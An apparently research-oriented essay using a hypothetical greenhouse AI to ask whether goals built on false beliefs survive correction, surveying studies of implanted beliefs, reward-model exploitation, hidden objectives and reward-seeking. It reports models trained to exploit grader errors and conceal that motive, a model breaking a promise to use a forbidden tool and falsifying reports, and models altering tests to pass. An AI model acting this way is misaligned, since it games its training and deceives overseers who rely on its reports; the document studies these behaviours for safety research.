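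A *k* of 5 has a different effect. The correction stops the coolers, but only because the AI finds cooling too expensive. It still likes a cool greenhouse, so if the price of cooling falls below 5, the coolers will start again even though the belief about the orchids is still corrected. A nursery would therefore be wrong to conclude that the goal was gone because the coolers had stopped.

Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a citizen who prefers democracy both for its own sake and as a way of fighting corruption. We could describe her as having either one preference that would survive the loss of its supporting belief or two preferences with the same content. They think the choice between these descriptions is partly a matter of psychology. The sum is the same under either description because it only adds the two contributions. But for an AI, the choice could matter to anyone who hopes to remove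 one part of the goal with a further edit and keep the other.

The AI would pay at most 100*p* + *k* for cooling, so the nursery could measure *k* by selling the orchids and raising the price of electricity until the coolers stopped. If the nursery still had the orchids, the same test would measure only the total. An AI with a *p* of 0.9 and a *k* of 0 would pay up to 90, and so would an AI with a *p* of 0.3 and a *k* of 60. After seeing two plants survive, the first would pay up to about 8 and the second up to about 60.

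Economists face a similar difficulty with people. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) uses "belief-dependent" in a different sense, to describe the preferences of people whose beliefs directly affect their well-being. Such preferences may explain why some patients at risk of an illness avoid being tested for it. According to Salonia, existing theories of these preferences either are hard to test or make it hard to identify beliefs and preferences at the same time.

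### Moving facts between belief and value

The model separates beliefs from values, and the modeler has some freedom in deciding what to count as which. The economists Stigler and Becker used this freedom extensively in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), treating everyone's basic tastes as fixed and identical and explaining apparent changes of taste in other ways. On their account, someone who loved shoulder pads in the 1980s and avoids them now wanted social distinction then and still wants it, but different clothes now provide it.

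The same move could make the persistent part of the greenhouse goal look derivative. One could say that the AI values tidy temperature records at 12, rather than cooling as such, and is certain that only a cool greenhouse will produce them. That belief could then be corrected. But suppose the AI learns that warm greenhouses produce equally tidy records, and it goes on cooling. Someone determined to keep calling the goal derivative could replace tidy records with another hidden good, and then another. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply to Stigler and Becker that such suppositions about underlying beliefs may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

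Strohmaier and Messerli answer the question by treating preferences as real states of mind. A preference is fundamental if no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, underlies and justifies it. Like Hume, they think the chain of justification has to stop somewhere, since a finite mind can't store an endless chain and a circular one is no better than circular reasoning. On this view, there is a fact about whether the AI wants tidy records, and an observer can't change it by describing the AI's past choices with a different model, though the fact may be hard to discover.

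Calling a goal purely final also leaves open which beliefs could affect it. Bradley doubts that people have any preferences that nothing they learned could change. He writes that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. If the AI discovered that the coolers were leaking a gas that poisoned the gardeners, and it cared about the gardeners, it might stop cooling even with a *k* of 12. So "no correction ends the goal" is true only of corrections about the orchids, since other things the AI might learn could still end it. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that information can change fundamental preferences, and require only that such preferences not be derived from other preferences.

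Whether a goal counts as final also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. In Bradley's formal scheme, only the values of complete worlds are fundamental, and the value of anything less specific, such as "Greenhouse 7 is cool", is derived from them. A goal that an engineer would call final can therefore count as derived. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that no mind can hold a separate preference about every possible world, so an actual agent's preferences about less specific things can be fundamental. Their sense of "fundamental" seems more useful for an AI whose edit concerned one greenhouse.

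The division comes from Hume, as Bradley and List (2008) note in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. Some philosophers hold instead that a rational agent's desire for something must match its beliefs about how good that thing is. If they are right, *k* also depends on a belief, and an AI that came to believe cooling was worthless in itself would have to lower *k*. David Lewis argued that this view conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, but *Desire Expectation Invariance* replies that his argument depends on a false assumption. If that is correct, his argument doesn't show that the mathematics rules the view out, and the claim that evidence can't change *k* is an assumption of the greenhouse model.

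### When the goal's terms refer to nothing

All these calculations assume that the AI can still tell which outcomes its goal is about, but some corrections make that assumption false. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, whose basic description of the world may not mention atoms. It now has a better model of the world but can't evaluate its goal in that model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that the agent takes to exist.

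The AI might make a more ordinary discovery, that builders removed the glass partitions years ago and the space it calls Greenhouse 7 is now part of one long hall. No value of *p* or *k* resolves this, because the AI first has to decide whether its goal now concerns the whole hall, the floor where Greenhouse 7 once stood, the air around one thermometer, or nothing.

Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which remain the same kind of thing whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal that stands in for them. For example, an AI whose goal is a low reading on thermometer 7 could achieve it by putting an ice pack on the thermometer.

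His own proposal is to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. Both models have a finite number of states. In each model, the agent's actions move the world from state to state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings with certain probabilities. The available actions and possible readings are the same in both models. The procedure then runs as follows:

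1. Take a map that assigns to each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one, and a second map that goes the other way.
2. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Do the same in the opposite direction.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
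4. Measure every mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states to which the map assigns it, weighted by the map's probabilities.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from random starting points found several solutions, each better than its near neighbours. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The right-hand square therefore got a value of 1 and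 the others 0, which is what most people would expect.

The map divided the middle square of the new corridor almost equally between the second and third squares of the old one, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. This made no difference to an agent that wanted to reach the end. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the third square of the old corridor, the same map would give the fourth square of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about a half, although nothing in the original goal supports the value of a half.

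De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. A different measure of mismatch might lead to a different map, and so a different goal.

A deeper difficulty is that the translation matches states by their role in prediction, regardless of why they mattered to the agent. A man might fear the ghost that rattles his door at night, then learn that a draught causes the rattling. If the draught in his new model behaves exactly as the ghost did in his old one, de Blanc's procedure matches the two, and the man ends up afraid of the draught. Hume expected the fear to disappear, and most people would agree with him. In the corridor, however, it seems right for the value to follow the predictive role, because the agent wanted to be at the right-hand end and the corridor still has one.

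De Blanc sets no level of mismatch at which the agent should conclude that its old goal referred to nothing and give it up. The search returns the best translation it finds, even if that translation is poor. An AI that used this method after learning about the missing partitions would assign the value it had placed on a cool Greenhouse 7 to some state of the hall and keep cooling.

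## Whether editing a model installs a goal, a belief or a habit

The greenhouse calculation assumed that an edit had given the AI a definite probability *p* that the orchids are delicate, or a definite value *k* for a cool greenhouse. Engineers can't set either number directly. They have to edit the network and then work out from its behaviour whether they have installed a belief, a goal, or a habit that depends on neither.

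### What each kind of edit leaves behind

Activation steering is the editing method least likely to add a supporting belief. An engineer who steered the AI towards cooling would not change what it has learned about orchids. Even if the AI said it was cooling for the orchids' sake, its cooling would not depend on any false belief that the AI could correct.

Steering can also act on something the model has beliefs about. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 against the model's internal representation of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. The model's behaviour shifted and it earned less reward, which suggests that it had been using the representation to decide what to do.

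A direct weight edit could install either a belief or a habit, depending on which weights the engineer rewrites. Engineers have mostly used such edits to change single facts in a model, such as which city a landmark is in. An edit that changed the temperature at which the AI thinks orchids die would give it a supporting belief. If it already cared about the orchids, it would adopt the temperature target as a derivative goal. But an edit to the weights that turn a thermometer reading into a command to the coolers could produce the same cooling as a habit, while the AI still believed, correctly, that the orchids are hardy.

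Training on demonstrations or reward strengthens a behaviour without determining why the model does it. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that researchers can train a model to behave in specific ways but don't control which objective it learns, and find out only from how it behaves in new situations. An AI rewarded for cooling Greenhouse 7 might come to want cool air, healthy orchids or the reward itself, or it might acquire only a habit of cooling the greenhouse.

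Synthetic document finetuning gives a model a belief but doesn't determine how the model acts on it. Documents about delicate orchids would lead the AI to cool the greenhouse only if it already cared about orchids, or about something else that their death would affect. An engineer who wants both the belief and the behaviour can combine documents with demonstrations and reward, as Marks and colleagues did.

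### A model trained to please its scorers

Many developers train language models on human ratings. People rate a model's answers, a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high scores from the second. Reward models imitate human judgement imperfectly, so a language model that knew about their mistakes could learn to pursue the score even when it knew that users wanted something else. Marks and colleagues set out to create this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

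Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. They then trained Haiku on 522,670 documents, written by another model, that presented the errors as the findings of an Oxford University study. The documents included paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. After this training, Haiku gave an average probability of 90% to the right answers in a multiple-choice test about the errors and the fictional background, compared with 42% before.

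Next, the researchers told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan its answers in a private scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the plans, then trained the model on the remaining ordinary questions and the answers, which exploited the errors. They reserved five errors for testing and filtered out examples in which any of the five could have come up. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting the other 47 errors and penalise it heavily for mentioning that reward models make errors.

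The model could exploit each of the five reserved errors with a different behaviour: adding a rhyme about the task itself after a poem, putting a colour word into answers in Spanish, complimenting users who write in Chinese, leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment, and ending legal answers with advice to call 911 about any crime. The researchers measured how often the model did these things when it had the opportunity.

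| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are two to four percentage points. The original model's rates are above zero because, for instance, some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

The model learned the information in the documents but its behavior hardly changed, as one would expect if they installed a belief without a goal. But this result is partly due to how the researchers trained the model. They put a tag in front of every document so that the model would not start producing similar documents unprompted. When they left the tag out, the documents alone made the model exploit the errors more often.

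The rise from 20% to 45% is more surprising, since no demonstration was meant to teach these five behaviours. Marks and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to do whatever it believes reward models favour. To test this, they gave the model several news articles, one of which described a new error in reward models, such as favouring blocks of computer code. They then asked the model about a different article, on solar panels for example, and checked whether the answer contained a pointless code block. Comparison articles attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. At first the model was about equally likely to adopt the new behaviour in either case. By the end of training it was more likely to do so when the article attributed the preference to reward models, and the difference had grown by 11 percentage points.

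### Whether the documents made the difference

A habit could explain these results if the model had practised the held-out behaviours. Marks and colleagues checked the demonstrations by hand and found that the filter had missed a few examples of those behaviours. They therefore repeated the training without the documents. The rate of held-out behaviours rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the 28-point rise in the main experiment depended on what the model had learned from the documents.

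The documents might still have just made it easier for the model to learn from the stray examples. So the researchers ran another version with documents and reinforcement learning but no demonstrations, and the held-out behaviours again became more common. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened a held-out behaviour in this version too, if it happened to appear in the same answer as a trained one. But they thought it more likely that the model linked both kinds of behaviour to pleasing reward models.

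The model that never saw the documents also became somewhat more inclined to follow newly described tastes of reward models over those of other people, though less so on average than the main model. This result remains unexplained, but it means that some of the tendency may come from the later training, or from the decline in answer quality that heavy training causes.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This increased both the trained and the held-out behaviours. When they instead trained only on demonstrations of high-scoring answers, the trained behaviours increased but the held-out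 ones became rarer than after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter had missed examples in which the model could have used a held-out behaviour but didn't, so imitating them taught it to refrain.

The test with new errors gave much weaker results on Llama. The model followed reward models' preferences only slightly more than people's, and the ranges of uncertainty largely overlapped. Llama may therefore have learned only to act out what its training documents describe, without any general aim of pleasing reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited errors and when it processed the documents about them, but this could happen with or without such an aim. The feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical material.

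Asking the model about its aims would not settle the question. After the demonstrations, Haiku mentioned reward models in 23% of its answers when asked why it wrote Python variable names in an unusual style. After reinforcement learning taught it to conceal this, the share of its answers that discussed reward-model errors fell from 39% to about 3% on questions designed to expose them.

Marks and colleagues also asked four teams of researchers to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Three teams had access to its training data and succeeded, one of them after 90 minutes. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. It could not rule out, among other explanations, that somebody had directly trained the model to do each odd thing, which would have made the behaviours a collection of habits. The training data would have been evidence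 against this, because it contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviours.

### What a correction would change

Marks and colleagues describe the model as having a *de dicto* desire to do what reward models rate highly, meaning that it wants to do whatever fits that description. A *de re* desire would be for the particular things that happen to fit it, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and would persist even if reward models turned out to rate them poorly.

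If the desire is *de dicto*, putting chocolate in recipes is a derivative goal. If the model learned that reward models give recipes with chocolate lower scores, it should leave chocolate out and do something else it thinks will score well, just as the investor gives up on Megamotors but still wants to make money. All 52 beliefs about the errors are false. Correcting them all would change how the model tries to please reward models, but would give it no reason to stop trying.

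Marks and colleagues did not test this prediction. They gave the model new beliefs about what scores well but didn't correct any old ones. A correction might also work less well on the 47 trained behaviours than on the five held-out ones. Training had rewarded the 47 directly, so some of them may have become habits, as turning on taps did for Hubin's woman. If the model kept adding chocolate after the correction but dropped the rhymes about its own poems, that would suggest that adding chocolate had become a habit or a final goal.

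The model may aim to please reward models only because it believes that one will score its answer. Testing this would require convincing the model that nothing would ever score it again, then checking whether it still added chocolate.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have come closer to testing a correction. They gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and compared their behaviour. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs.

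The researchers first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, and it didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from documents that European Union law prefers a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. The model had inferred this belief about the leadership itself, and the researchers found it only by examining the model's written reasoning. Someone trying to remove a goal by correcting the belief behind it could miss the relevant belief in the same way.

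Their solution was to set two parties against each other. In one copy, the documents treated it as a fact that the grader prefers one style and the leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Let *R*₁ be the rate at which the first copy uses the style that its grader supposedly prefers, and *R*₂ the rate at which the second copy uses that same style. The measure is the gap:

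*R*₁ − *R*₂

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the leadership, and near zero if it follows neither or gives them equal weight. The researchers averaged the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) over many tasks, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move further.

They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after training one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed on average to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, but the method still gave a misleading result for a model whose training they knew.

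The most striking results come from saved copies of OpenAI's o3, taken early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model needed a certain file-editing tool to finish its work, but it could get administrator rights only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers used documents to teach some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and to teach others the reverse.

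| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports. The late copy had been breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the main change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The documents that instilled this belief also said the leadership wants the task finished, so it is unlikely that the model kept its promise out of loyalty to the company. It seems to have become honest because it believed honesty scores well, and nothing in the result suggests that it stopped caring about its score.

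Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on other models. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it learned to pass by altering the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the trained one. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the cheating methods, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the increase.

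The o3 results have other possible explanations. The documents may have changed the model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about the grader. In the early copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both discussed honesty so much. The documents about the grader may also have been more believable than those about the leadership, although that would not explain why the gap grew during the run. Later copies might have been better at absorbing or recalling the documents, but Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor several other explanations could account for the gap's growth. The gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

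The evidence still comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret because a model could often answer direct questions about an implanted preference but fail to recall it during a task. A model that seeks reward and one that ignores it might therefore behave alike. Similarly, the greenhouse AI could correctly say that its orchids are hardy but not use that knowledge when it sets the coolers.

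The researchers did not try to establish why a model wants to please its grader. It might want approval for its own sake, or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions connected with Apollo Research, current models probably want approval for its own sake, though there may be a continuum between the two motives. Correcting a model's beliefs about the grader would have different effects in the two cases. A model that wants approval for its own sake will redirect its efforts when it learns what the grader really rewards. A model that only wants to avoid retraining would lose its reason to seek approval if it learned that the grader had no power over it, but it would keep its underlying goal.

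### Documents about the model's own character

Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of their documents, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour described. An earlier Anthropic experiment had included such descriptions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained each model on one of two sets of documents about *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. In one set, Claude aims above all to maximise its reward and always hacks when it can, and hacking is the most efficient way to get reward. In the other, Claude aims above all to do what users intend and never hacks, and following their intent is the most efficient way to get reward. Neither set contained examples of hacking.

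The largest model in the experiment hacked in 4.7% of its answers before this training, 9.1% after the documents in favour of hacking, and 3.5% after the documents against it. The corresponding rates for a version of Haiku were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two other models only partly followed this pattern. One did not hack more after the documents in favour, and the other did not hack less after the documents against.

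Perhaps the models already had some tendency to seek reward, and the documents changed their beliefs about how to get it. As some support for this, the largest model mentioned maximising reward in its private reasoning in 0.5% of cases at first and in 2.2% after training on the documents against hacking, even though it hacked less. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the documents' claim that serving users brings the most reward. Alternatively, the models may have learned a description of Claude and begun to act in character. Each set of documents mixed claims about what Claude wants with claims about what works, so the results fit either explanation.

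If a model was acting in character, its supporting belief would be about itself, something like "I am a system that maximises reward". Hume's examples include nothing like this. The man who wants the fruit is wrong about it, and he can find out by tasting it. But a model that believes it maximises reward, and acts accordingly, makes its belief true, so evidence from its own behaviour would confirm the belief.

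The effects were fairly easy to weaken. Hu and colleagues, who call their work preliminary, gave the models further training similar to that of commercial assistants. This removed nearly all of the increase in deception and in attempts to tamper with Python tests, and left at most slight increases in ordinary reward hacking. Some influence of the documents may have remained undetected, though. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, which reduced reward-seeking reasoning to very low levels, and then put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. The models that had seen documents in favour of hacking reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

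### Whether these models have goals at all

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still deny that any of the models has a goal. They could say that training gave Haiku a disposition to produce whatever it associates with high scores, and that talk of what it wants adds nothing. Marks and colleagues say they use such language for convenience. They count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including new ones, and they don't require the model to represent the objective internally. It is unclear whether Haiku meets even this standard, since it exploited the held-out errors in fewer than half of the cases where it could have.

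Many philosophers would reply that a goal requires only suitable dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have both. In one such theory, Robert Stalnaker's, a desire is a disposition to act on one's beliefs about how to fulfil it, much as in the greenhouse example. A belief is a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The late copy of o3 fits this description fairly well in the promise task, because it did what would have earned a high score if its implanted belief had been true. Some versions of the theory also require one to be disposed to have conscious experiences, so on those versions the behaviour is not enough.

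Stalnaker's definitions explain belief in terms of desire and desire in terms of belief, so they are hard to apply to an unfamiliar system. If a model puts chocolate in a salad dressing, it may like chocolate, or it may want a high score and believe that chocolate earns one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. Researchers disagree about what drives language models have, if any, and there may be no fact about which of several equally good descriptions is right. In ordinary conversation, it is also hard to tell a model's actions from its statements, because it only writes.

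The contrastive experiments reduce the problem. The researchers know which belief they tried to implant and can check that the model reports it, so they can hold that belief fixed while they look for the goal. Breaking a promise by using a forbidden tool is also more clearly an action than writing a recipe. But the experiments can't show that the model has the same goal across tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a particular range of tasks, and think the same model might attend to graders when it writes code and to users when it chats.

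The first three steps of the greenhouse argument do not require the AI to have a goal in any richer sense than Stalnaker's. A learned disposition to cool the greenhouse could depend on the belief about the orchids, while a goal with the same content might not.

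## Whether the AI would discover that the belief is false

The false belief about orchids can support the temperature goal only until the AI discovers that the belief is false. It will discover this only if it is able to notice the mistake and has no strong reason to avoid noticing. Researchers have tested whether language models can notice such mistakes by implanting false claims in them and then pressing them to reject the claims. Whether an AI could have a reason to stay ignorant is mostly a question for decision theory.

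### How deep an implanted belief goes

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, implanted false claims in Claude 3.5 Haiku by finetuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim. Afterwards the model usually gave the false answer to multiple-choice and open questions. In a harder test, they gave it full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely. Belief in the false claims fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. One version of Haiku, trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, used the cube to solve a physics problem but picked out the true law when it saw both described.

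The greenhouse AI could be in the same position. It might set the coolers by the false threshold every day, yet choose the true account of orchids over the false one if someone showed it both. Whether it discovered the mistake would then depend on whether its work led it to compare them.

*Believe It or Not* describes a more demanding set of tests. The researchers counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related reasoning, kept it under challenge, and represented it internally in the way it represented real knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods:

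- **Prompting.** They put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions.
- **Direct editing.** They changed selected weights with AlphaEdit, a method that replaces one association with another.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** They trained the model on 40,000 documents about the claim, mixed with as many pages of ordinary web text.

One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model used this claim in related reasoning, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and document-trained models relied on the false temperature in such tasks, but directly edited models mostly didn't.

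The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model.

AlphaEdit may do better in a fairer test. It replaces single items in short sentences, so the researchers had to split each elaborate false story into many such sentences, which the model did not connect. A belief about the temperature at which one kind of orchid dies is closer to what the method was designed for.

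The researchers also used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using only a network's activations. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the claims implanted by prompting or documents as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to pick out the false ones. They tested each probe on a subject absent from its training data. The table gives the results for synthetic documents.

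| Kind of false claim | Example | Llama 70B, asked to find the error in a text making the claim | Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually missed it | Missed all the claims |
| Event shortly before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually missed it | Missed 3 of 5 |
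| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually missed it | Detected them |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often found it | Detected them |

The results for the latest events need some caution. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the false versions often seemed likelier to the model even before training. Detection by a probe also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on traces of that difference.

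A model might also only pretend to believe a claim. To check for this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then tested situations where the false answer would cause real harm, which these models are trained to avoid. For recent events and technical falsehoods, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained model.

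Newer evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed answers that relied on false claims. These words appeared strongly in the unedited model. In a model finetuned on documents about one false claim, they appeared strongly for other false claims but not for that one. The finetuned model could still recognise falsehoods in general, but not the one it had learned. However, the lens only shows whether certain words come up, so a model could doubt a claim in a way that this measure misses.

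Sutradhar and Roger were mainly trying to make prompting work better. They trained a single model to believe whatever false claim they placed in a marked part of its instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, the model treated new claims as true in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. But when a user pushed back, it gave up these beliefs more readily than a model finetuned on a claim gave up that claim.

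### What more reasoning achieves

Hume's man stops wanting the fruit when someone convinces him that it tastes bad. An AI reasoning its way out of a goal might have to find the false belief on its own, and so far extra reasoning has done little to expose implanted beliefs.

*Believe It or Not* implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model was told to think critically, look for contradictions with other things it knew, and reason for up to 30 steps or for an imagined working day. None of this consistently weakened the beliefs. After about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), the model only repeated itself. In one case it recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F.

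The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the claim was blatantly false, but from the truth to the falsehood if the claim was more plausible. The documents had also supplied invented background and evidence for each claim, so even careful reasoning that relied on this material would often lead to the false conclusion.

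Pointing out a contradiction did not help much either. When the researchers gave models a fact that conflicted with the implanted claim, the models often replied that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding" and continued to accept both.

The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning before using that method to implant the claims, and the claims took hold as firmly as usual. A warning at the top of every training document, stating that the document was meant to make a language model believe something false, weakened only the most blatantly false claims. When asked, the models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but during training they either didn't use this ability or absorbed the claims regardless.

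One change did prevent the belief from forming. The researchers trained a model on conversations that included an instruction saying that the claim was false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction, the model stopped giving the false answers. They suggest that the training taught the model to play a role without changing its beliefs.

Across several model families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims as firmly as smaller ones or more so. But all of these models were from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers note that developers may never have trained them to use longer reasoning to question what they firmly believe. Such training could change the results, though the researchers think the skill might be too specialised for developers to train it much.

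### Which falsehoods are hardest to find

The strength of an implanted belief depended heavily on how plausible the claim had been beforehand. The researchers measured prior plausibility by the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most measures of belief strength, prior plausibility accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. Less plausible claims also needed more documents to implant.

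A falsehood should also be harder to find if the AI knows few other things that bear on it, though the experiments did not vary this separately from plausibility. An inverse cube law conflicts with much of what a model has learned about planets and satellites, and any of it could expose the error. Similarly, the claim that all orchids die above 20°C conflicts with what the AI has read about orchids in tropical forests. But the claim that the rare hybrid in Greenhouse 7 dies above 20°C conflicts with almost nothing the AI knows, so an engineer who wanted the temperature goal to last would choose that claim.

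A claim can have plenty of invented support even when it is isolated from contrary evidence. In *Believe It or Not*, more varied documents made models use a claim in more kinds of reasoning, and related beliefs sometimes changed to fit it. For example, believing that gravity follows an inverse-cube law changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Such changes remove some of the conflicts that might have revealed that the claim was false.

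How far implanted beliefs spread is not settled. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models finetuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of illness. The documents changed the models' attitudes in answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks. Attitudes to social issues may spread differently from a definite fact such as an oven temperature. If an implanted belief spreads only a little, it runs into fewer contradictions, but it may also fail to support the implanted goal, because it has to affect how the AI runs the coolers and not only what it says about orchids.

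Finetuning can also damage the knowledge that an AI would need to catch the error. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and names they had made up, such as the Ondari River. Models finetuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, although their scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics did not change noticeably.

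So a false belief is hardest to detect by reasoning when it is plausible and isolated, and a goal that rests on such a belief is the best protected. The error may still be easy to detect by observation. The AI would learn more about the hybrid by keeping one orchid at 23°C for a month than by any amount of reflection.

Reading can also lead an AI to reject a false belief when reasoning alone doesn't. *Believe It or Not* reports that when a search tool returned web pages with the true account, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially, and by more than it did under argument. Wang and colleagues had expected something similar, since an AI on a long task might find evidence against a claim, reason about it and drop the claim. But web pages supporting the false account also swayed unedited models, and for most kinds of claim the effect was about as large. The models seem to have deferred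 to whatever the pages said. The greenhouse AI couldn't rely on the web anyway, because nobody may have written about its hybrid.

An AI might also notice signs that someone had edited it. When asked whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, models often named the implanted claim. This shows that the claim was salient to the models, but not that they doubted it. In a related test, models named the claim about as often when told that their recent training had been true as when told that it had been false.

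### Whether the AI has a reason to look

Even if a trial on one orchid would settle the matter, the AI has to want to run it. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that when evidence takes no resources to gather, gathering it never lowers the expected value that the agent calculates for its decision.

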